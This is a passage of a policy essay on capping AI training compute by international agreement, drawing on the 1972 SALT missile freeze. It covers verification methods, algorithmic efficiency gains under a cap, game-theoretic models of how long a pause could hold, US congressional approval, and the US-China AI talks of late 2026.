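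Counting chips is a compromise between these extremes, as counting launchers was in 1972. A chip count indicates how much training a country could carry out, but a FLOP limit also depends on someone checking what the chips are doing.

### Checking what the chips are doing

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examined how rival governments could check compliance with an AI agreement. They interviewed 18 experts and considered computing that used thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would need to confirm that the computing a country declared followed the rules, and that the country was not doing more in secret at known or hidden data centres.

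The authors propose six largely independent layers of verification:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | each chip keeps a protected record of its work | governments may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | devices copy data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
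| Sensors | power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblowers | staff report violations through protected channels | depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | each government uses its own spies and surveillance | other countries cannot easily check the findings |

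With sensors, for example, inspectors would rerun a sample of the declared work on chips they trusted and compare the results. They would then use power readings to estimate the site's total computing and check for undeclared work. To hide a training run, a country would have to falsify both the declared work and the total.

Baker and colleagues think that any one layer could verify compliance if fully built, and that several together would compensate for one another's weaknesses. As of July 2025, however, much of the technology did not exist or had not faced a serious attempt to defeat it. The human layers could start sooner, but no one knows how effective they would be.

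Estimates of the time needed for the hardware vary. Astral Codex Ten gives one to two years for the monitoring technology in Plan A. The MIRI proposal relies on a 2024 estimate of two to five years for chip features that could withstand a government secretly trying to defeat them, and reports no known significant progress since. Until those features are ready, it calls for inspectors in the data centres or for the chips to be switched off. It also suggests connecting chips with cables that are too slow for training but fast enough for running finished models, since training with 2025 methods requires much more data to pass between chips.

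All of this requires the access for inspectors that the 1972 negotiators avoided. Coe and Vaynman's warning that inspectors may learn too much applies strongly to data centres, which can hold military secrets, customer data and the models themselves. Baker and his co-authors therefore favour methods that confirm a claim without revealing the information behind it. The MIRI draft allows lighter inspection at sensitive sites, though it acknowledges that other countries might see this as unfair.

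The MIRI draft also lets a suspected country obstruct an inspection. A surprise visit needs consensus on a council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors. A veto would arouse suspicion, and the other government could still act on its own intelligence, but the complaint would remain unsettled, as many did in the Standing Consultative Commission.

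Hidden chips are a further problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Alexander reports the group's calculation that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Any such calculation depends heavily on how much more the project could do with the same chips as its methods improved.

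### Whether AI has an equivalent of naval tonnage

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, opposes any binding agreement. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleship tonnage. When Japan left the treaty system in 1934, the other members had spent years designing their fleets around limits that Japan no longer observed. It also cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed before secretly building a huge weapons programme.

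R Street expects AI to be even harder to control. It argues that no count of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, tracks capability, and that lawful research would look the same as banned research. "There is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain," it concludes, recommending talks, crisis channels and voluntary norms instead.

None of the three proposals counts parameters, so that part of the objection does not apply to them. Chips are physical goods made in a few factories, and large clusters of them are hard to hide. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors with access to staff, records and hardware could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. This answers the objection well for known laboratories and data centres, where inspectors would be present, but less well for a secret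 site.

R Street's argument about research is stronger. MIRI replies that few people can do frontier work. It estimates that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical. Governments could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But MIRI concedes that a few researchers working on a different approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

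The naval example also shows that a countable unit is not enough to stop a competition. The MIRI paper cites the 1922 treaty as a precedent because its members declared their ships and scrapped dozens of them, but according to R Street, the treaty only redirected the competition. The launcher freeze had a similar result, and a training cap could too.

### Growth under a fixed cap

The simplest way to build a better model under a fixed cap is to find a better algorithm. Scher and his co-authors cite Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability had fallen by a factor of three each year. A laboratory could therefore stay at 10²⁴ FLOP and still produce stronger models every year, just as the United States added MIRVs without adding launchers.

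Developers can also improve a finished model through further training, which may use relatively little compute to teach it to reason through problems or use software. The 2023 treaty had no separate limit for such training. The MIRI draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to each run, and its definitions do not specify whether several runs on the same model count together. Inspectors could refuse to approve a suspicious series of runs above 10²² FLOP, but a developer could carry out repeated runs below that level without telling anyone.

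A third possibility is to use more computing power when running the model, for example by letting it work longer on each question. A training cap does not count this. The MIRI paper acknowledges it as an early sign that the paper's approach could weaken, and warns that controls on use would be more intrusive than controls on training. In August 2025 the paper's view was that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the development of superintelligence much. That judgement may already be out of date, since Alexander says coding agents, which write and run software on their own, took over quickly in early 2026.

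Finally, a developer can copy from a stronger model by training a smaller one on its answers. The cap counts only the compute used to train the smaller model, although that model benefits from everything that went into training the stronger one. Dozens of models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP already exist and could be copied this way, and anyone can download many of them. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would see the training data for any run above 10²² FLOP and could stop copying in those runs, but not in smaller ones.

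Algorithmic gains alone could add up quickly under a fixed cap. If the cap is C and methods become g times as efficient each year, a run at the cap after t years is equivalent to a run of C × gᵗ with the original methods. The table sets C at 10²⁴ FLOP and t at five years, the length of the 1972 freeze. Its last column shows how many chips could do the work of the original 10,000 after five years.

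| Yearly gain (g) | Gain after five years | Value of a run at the cap, in original FLOP | Chips needed to match 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7.6 times | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | about 1,300 |
| 3 times | 243 times | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 41 |
| 6 times | 7,776 times | 7.8 × 10²⁷ | 1 or 2 |

Only the middle rate comes from a measured trend. The other two, half and twice the middle one, are assumptions that show how sensitive the result is to the rate. Doubling the yearly gain multiplies the five-year result by 32, so even a modest error in the estimate changes it a great deal.

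Progress can also jump suddenly, which the average doesn't show. According to the MIRI draft, Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold gain, or about two years of ordinary progress at once. A similar discovery during a cap could undermine it with little warning.

A 243-fold gain would not make a model 243 times as dangerous, and MIRI's paper points out that nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous model. The gain therefore cannot be compared directly with the rise of about 80 per cent in American missile warheads under the launcher freeze. But throw-weight limited how many warheads a MIRVed missile could carry, and test flights revealed MIRVs, whereas a better algorithm is information that people can copy very easily.

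The cap would still prevent a great deal of growth. If training compute kept doubling every six months, as the United Nations brief describes for the past decade, it would grow 1,024-fold in five years. Multiplied by a 243-fold gain in efficiency, that is nearly 250,000-fold growth, or about 18 doublings. A cap would prevent about 10 of those doublings and leave the 8 that come from efficiency. The trend in compute might slow anyway because of cost.

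Efficiency gains would do the most harm to verification. If efficiency tripled each year, after five years 41 chips could do what took 10,000 at the start. Intelligence services could probably find the larger cluster, but the smaller one would be very hard to detect and far below the thousands of chips that Baker and his co-authors had in mind. By then, an unmonitored run of 10²² FLOP would achieve as much as a run of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, more than twice the limit above which the draft bans training.

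### Whether a cap would slow the gains

These figures hold only if a cap leaves the pace of research unchanged, which is unlikely. Researchers test new methods by training models with them, so less compute means fewer experiments. Some methods also help only at large scale. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but gave no source. If that is roughly right, a strict cap would block many algorithmic gains as well as the extra compute.

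For this reason, another participant, who had worked on Plan A, preferred a version that would tightly restrict the chip supply. He expected algorithmic progress to continue, but much more slowly, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years. This is his personal judgement, but it shows why the amount of hardware matters even to someone mainly worried about algorithms.

A cap could also have the opposite effect, because companies that cannot use more compute have a stronger reason to get more out of what they have, as the superpowers perhaps did with their existing silos. The rate of three times a year comes from a period without a cap, so it cannot show which effect would be stronger.

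### Restricting research or lowering the cap

The MIRI draft addresses the problem by banning research on significantly better training methods for general-purpose AI, on methods for spreading training across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. The draft acknowledges that restricting research is normally a bad idea. It argues that without the ban, consumer computers would eventually become powerful enough to train dangerous models, and that governments might be unable to monitor those computers and should not want to.

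The draft also allows for a lower cap. A technical body would test models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to see what a given amount of compute could produce. Its director could change the thresholds immediately if delay posed a security risk. But the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and any member could veto approval. Either the United States or China could therefore block a lasting reduction, even as methods improved.

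The 2023 draft treaty did not restrict research. It relied on a yearly review to adjust the limit as dangerous systems came to need less compute. Neither draft lowers the cap on a fixed schedule, which would soon be hard to maintain. To offset threefold yearly gains in efficiency, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years. That is below the level at which MIRI's monitoring starts, and 16 H100s could reach it in three days.

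Plan A is nearly the opposite. It would publish AI research openly and let compute grow, while trying to ensure that most progress came from compute rather than better algorithms. This is as if SALT I had allowed more launchers but restricted MIRVs. A practical advantage is that governments can see new data centres much more easily than new ideas. But if methods spread freely, the plan also has to account for home computers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A suggests tradable quotas or redesigned chips if consumer hardware production heads towards twice its current level.

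Some readers of the announcement thought publishing research was a serious mistake. One argued that researchers would probably discover and share an algorithm that could produce superintelligence on modest hardware, whatever happened to the large data centres. A member of the project replied that restricting what researchers could discuss would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter said secrecy might not protect the deal, because if only Washington and Beijing knew of such an algorithm, each could run it in secret and neither could be sure the other had not.

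## How long a cap on AI training could last, and how it could be approved and ended

Missile launchers take years to build, which helped make a five-year freeze workable. The Soviet Union added 308 ICBMs in 1970, more than in any other year of the talks. At that pace, a year of cheating would have enlarged the missile force allowed by the 1972 agreement by about 13 per cent, and American satellites would have photographed the new silos. An AI developer can finish a training run in weeks, inside a building that looks the same from above whether or not a run is under way. How long a cap could last therefore depends on the response window, the time a state has to act when the other side secretly breaks a pause.

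### Why a pause gets harder to hold

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the response window in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026). One country leads and another follows six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning the methods it picks up from the leader. If its own research moves at speed a, the gap in capability is G, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, then a follower facing a leader that has stopped catches up in

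T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

months. Diffusion fades as the gap closes, because less remains to copy, so catching up takes longer than the original six months. The formula treats a as constant. In the full model a grows with compute, and Gan chose the other values so that catching up takes 12 months, an estimate he took from the AI Futures Project. Those values imply that the follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion.

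Suppose both countries pause research on more capable systems but keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity rises with the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that secretly restarts research after a year has the same gap to close but twice the research capacity. It would catch up sooner with the leader, which is still paused, so the response window is shorter.

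A shorter window requires better monitoring, which costs money. In Gan's example each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond, and 1.0 if both race. Monitoring uncovers cheating at a rate of m findings a month, so a cheater facing a window of w months escapes with probability e^(−mw). Cheating therefore pays 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw) on average. A country complies if that is no more than 2.5, which requires

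mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383.

Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
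| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The window reaches its critical length at month 18.9. The next table shows how much that date changes when Gan varies one assumption at a time.

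| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never starts |

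Shared safety research makes cheating less attractive because it reduces the risk of cooperating and so raises the payoff from cooperation. The example assumes a 36-month pause, and its calculation applies only until month 31.8. After that, the scheduled restart would come before a cheater could catch up.

Gan calls the example illustrative and warns that the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. He chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost, and writes that no evidence guides the values behind the payoffs. He also gave the follower a fixed 12 months to answer a secret advance by the leader. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation can end at month 12.4. When he replaces the game's risks with the much higher ones in the AI Futures Project's scenario, an agreement is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous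 that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating.

The model also assumes that overtaking a frozen rival is valuable in itself. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the highest level of capability first. Deterrence also leaves a good deal of risk, because at the minimum level of monitoring a cheater would escape detection until it was too late about 68 per cent of the time.

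Recent estimates of China's position suggest that Gan's main example may overstate how long cooperation would last. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts Chinese models about six months behind, which matches the assumed lag, and American computing power at about 16 times China's. In the model, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute does research at a quarter of the leader's speed, but the main example gives the follower only 13 per cent. In the closest variation, which uses 27 per cent, cooperation ends at month 8. This comparison assumes that Chinese developers devote the same share of their compute to research as American developers and use it equally well.

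A cap on training compute also leaves developers free to look for better algorithms, whereas the two countries in Gan's model stop research on more capable systems. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year while compute quadruples, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, doubling about every 3.3 months. That is close to the version of the model in which compute doubles every three months and cooperation ends at month 10.9. The comparison is rough, since better algorithms would also change the starting point of any secret restart, but it suggests that a cap would be harder to maintain than a full pause.

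Five years looks very long by this standard. For two countries with equal capability and compute, Gan supposes that a secret programme becomes decisive once it has made as much progress as 12 months at full speed would originally have produced. After d months of pause, the window is then

(12/ln 2) × ln(1 + 2^(−d/12))

months. It starts at 12 months and falls to 3.86 after two years. After five years it would be about 0.53 months, or 16 days. Gan does not carry the formula that far, and compute might not keep doubling every six months for that long.

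The model's response window shrinks because chips accumulate. If both countries froze their stock of chips, it would stay the same, so a hardware freeze could plausibly last longer than a cap on training runs alone. But the freeze would also take away computing power that ordinary AI services need. A shorter pause would lose some of the safety benefit. In the model, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, which falls to 27 per cent with a 12-month pause and 7 per cent with a 24-month one. Those figures assume that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, the chance is still 79 per cent with a 24-month pause.

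### Setting the conditions for an end

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a paper for a July 2026 workshop, Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, proposes a procedure for deciding when a cap on AI training could safely end. He assumes a limit on training compute, signed by China and the members of NATO, which would last five years. Meanwhile, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which governments could safely raise the limit. These would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to accept the conditions. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the cap by two years or end it.

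An expiry date is easy to verify, but it does not show whether AI has become safer. Finke considers alternatives that depend more directly on safety, but each has problems. A panel of experts could judge whether the danger had fallen, but governments might not accept its judgement. Governments could instead end the cap after a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep it could cause an incident on purpose. Leaving the conditions for ending the cap until later lets governments start with a limit they can check.

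Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, two months less than the Interim Agreement required. He is thinking of a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member would have time to leave and stay ahead. Notice would do less to protect the remaining members from the country that was leaving, because it would help them only if that country kept to the limit until the notice ran out and they could check that it did.

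He raises a serious objection to any fixed term. Developers who expect the cap to end could use the time to prepare for a burst of development, and governments might need extra rules to stop them. A known end date would also give interested parties a set time to lobby. The first problem is worse in Gan's model, because chips that a company stockpiles for a lawful restart would also speed up an unlawful one.

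Finke surveys treaties on arms and the environment, including the ABM Treaty, but leaves out the Interim Agreement signed with it. The agreement would have been a useful case because its five-year term ended before a successor was finished. It supports his worry about preparation, since Kissinger's office was pleased that new American submarines, missiles and bombers would be nearly ready when the freeze came up for review. It also gives a rough test of his two-year extension. Two more years would have kept the freeze in force until October 1979, past the signing of SALT II that June, but the United States never ratified SALT II. An extension might therefore give governments enough time to negotiate a successor but not to approve it.

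The 1972 accords also used a design that his survey leaves out. The temporary freeze relied on the ABM Treaty's compliance body, which outlasted the freeze because the treaty had no end date. An AI agreement could likewise put inspections and the new organisation in a permanent treaty and the numerical cap in a temporary one.

### A standstill from the day of signature

Neither Gan nor Finke applies the Interim Agreement's other devices to AI, so how those devices would work there is a matter of inference. A training cap would probably need the standstill most. In 1972 it covered the 130 days between signature and entry into force. The estimates in the MIRI draft imply that a cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete about 110 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. The draft also lets people keep using models trained before the agreement, so a company that expected a cap would have a strong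 reason to train as much as it could before it took effect.

A standstill would be harder to carry out than it was in 1972. The Defense Department was paying for the missile-defence site in Montana, so Laird could order the contractors to stop. Private companies do most frontier training, and an American president could not stop them the way a customer can stop a contractor. He would need existing legal powers, new ones from Congress or the companies' consent. The companies might agree. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for a slower pace in September 2026. But a promise from those three companies would not cover their competitors, including the Chinese ones.

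Checking a standstill would also be difficult. The superpowers already had satellites when they signed SALT I, but inspectors might not enter data centres until an AI agreement took effect. Until then, each government would depend on its own intelligence, which could find the large clusters but not show what they were computing. The two governments could reduce this risk by admitting inspectors before signing, or by signing only after they had tested the monitoring equipment.

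### Approval by joint resolution, and section 33

A joint resolution suits an AI cap better than it suited the missile freeze. The freeze limited weapons the government owned, so a short resolution allowing Nixon to accept it was enough. A training cap would restrict companies, so it would require legal powers to license large training runs, inspect data centres and punish violations. Both houses of Congress could approve the agreement and create those powers in the same law.

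The law would be longer than the 1972 one and would give members of Congress more to amend. Senators could easily produce another Jackson amendment. They might demand that any later agreement preserve the American lead in chips, which could make such an agreement impossible to negotiate. In practice a joint resolution would also need more than a simple majority in the Senate, as it did in 1972. Ending debate on most legislation now takes 60 of 100 senators, while a treaty needs 67 if all are present.

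Section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, now in 22 U.S.C. 2573, probably does not cover a cap on ordinary commercial AI training, because it applies only to limits on U.S. armed forces or armaments. A model that a company sells to offices and programmers is hard to describe as an armament, and a limit on private firms does not obviously limit the armed forces.

The argument is weaker for models that the armed forces train or use. The 2023 draft treaty would ban military as well as civilian development above its limit, and a ban on training a model for cyberattacks or choosing targets looks much more like arms control. Officials who had presented advanced AI as a source of decisive military power would also struggle to tell Congress that a limit on it had nothing to do with armaments. Section 33 might therefore apply to part of a cap.

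If section 33 did not apply at all, a president could announce a voluntary cap without going to Congress, but the announcement would not give him power over a company that ignored the cap. The need to regulate private developers is therefore a stronger reason to involve Congress than section 33 is.

### Unequal ceilings

The 1972 agreement allowed the Soviet Union about 38 per cent more missile launchers than the United States. Washington accepted this as a temporary arrangement, offset by its lead in warheads and bombers. A freeze on AI chips at existing levels would be far more lopsided. The United States would hold about 16 times as much computing power as China, if the estimate from 80,000 Hours is right.

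Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Their argument concerns a permanent disadvantage, so Beijing might still accept an unequal limit for a short term if the agreement specified that the next one would start afresh, as the 1972 agreement did. China also has some strengths that a count of chips would miss. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* puts China ahead in open-source models and power generation.

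But Beijing would have to trust that the next agreement would be different. The Soviet Union conceded equal ceilings at Vladivostok when both sides already had similar numbers of launchers and bombers. To reach equality in chips, the United States would have to stop adding them for years while China built or bought many more, or give up most of its advantage.

An equal limit on each training run avoids that problem on paper, because both countries could stop at 10²⁴ FLOP however many chips they owned. But the United States would still have far more chips when the cap ended. Unless the agreement also limited the stock of chips, China would be accepting a disadvantage in the race that followed.

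In Gan's model, dividing compute more fairly can also make an agreement less stable. A follower six months behind with equal compute could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for an agreement to start at his baseline monitoring cost. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement would need a window of only 3.45 months and could start. Cooperation lasts longer when the follower expects a larger share of the gains. If it expected 55 per cent of the control in a contested race instead of half, cooperation would last until month 25.7, compared with month 10.8 if it expected 45 per cent. Offering China a larger stake in a later settlement might therefore satisfy it at less risk than transferring chips immediately.

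Some writers think the United States could act without a deal. The ChinaTalk newsletter's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. Slower American progress would leave them less to follow. The article concludes that limits on American compute would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Gan agrees that diffusion gives a leader some room, but in his main example the follower overtakes if the leader halts completely for more than 12 months. These conclusions are compatible because the article considers a slowdown and Gan's example is a complete halt.

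### The duty to negotiate and statements at expiry

The Interim Agreement required both sides to keep negotiating but set no penalty for failing to agree. Finke's organisation would have a more definite job, because it would have to produce conditions, but governments could still reject them. The American threat to abandon the ABM Treaty if talks failed also did not produce the fuller treaty on time, so a threat that would hurt the country making it is a poor substitute for an agreed default.

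The choice of default would matter more for AI than it did for missiles. When the missile freeze expired, a few months of delay changed the balance of launchers very little. If a training cap expired during negotiations, developers with prepared data centres could start large runs the same day. The cap could instead continue automatically with looser limits, or rise in small steps that both governments had agreed in advance. Finke also envisages gradual increases, but leaves the new organisation to set the conditions for them.

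Parallel statements like those of 1977 would be a weak way to extend an AI cap that expired before a fuller treaty was ready. They worked for launchers because each government controlled its own forces and could watch the other's by satellite. A statement of intent would not give inspectors a right to stay in a data centre after the agreement that admitted them had lapsed. It would not bind private companies either, and if the American law enforcing the cap expired with the agreement, the president might lose the power to keep his word. Congress could avoid that by making the law last longer than the agreement, and a permanent inspection treaty would preserve inspectors' access. With both in place, matching statements might keep a cap in effect for a few months.

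### The talks by December 2026

Washington and Beijing were far from agreeing to a cap. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed at the White House to set up what the American side calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue. It was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. China described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

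It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spoke of the dialogue as already established and expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He said that Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). Press reports of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November describe what the leaders agreed but mention no session of the dialogue.

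Bessent's main result from Shenzhen was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He said it would not affect competition between the two countries, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The understanding is closer in form to the parallel statements of 1977 than to the Interim Agreement they replaced.

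On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details or timetable. The announcement was a shift for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China. But in Shenzhen that week he had called the technology "almost completely good", and VOA also quotes him opposing anything that would "control or stifle" it. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, his administration had tightened controls on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Washington could trade these controls for a cap, much as it used its ABM programme to bargain for the freeze, but it has not offered to do so.

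Congress may both support a cap and make it harder to negotiate one with China. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. GZERO Media expected Democrats to take control of both houses and members to add export controls to the annual defence bill. Even if Congress wanted to restrain American companies, it might be just as determined to keep chips from China, and Beijing would probably want access to chips as part of any bargain.
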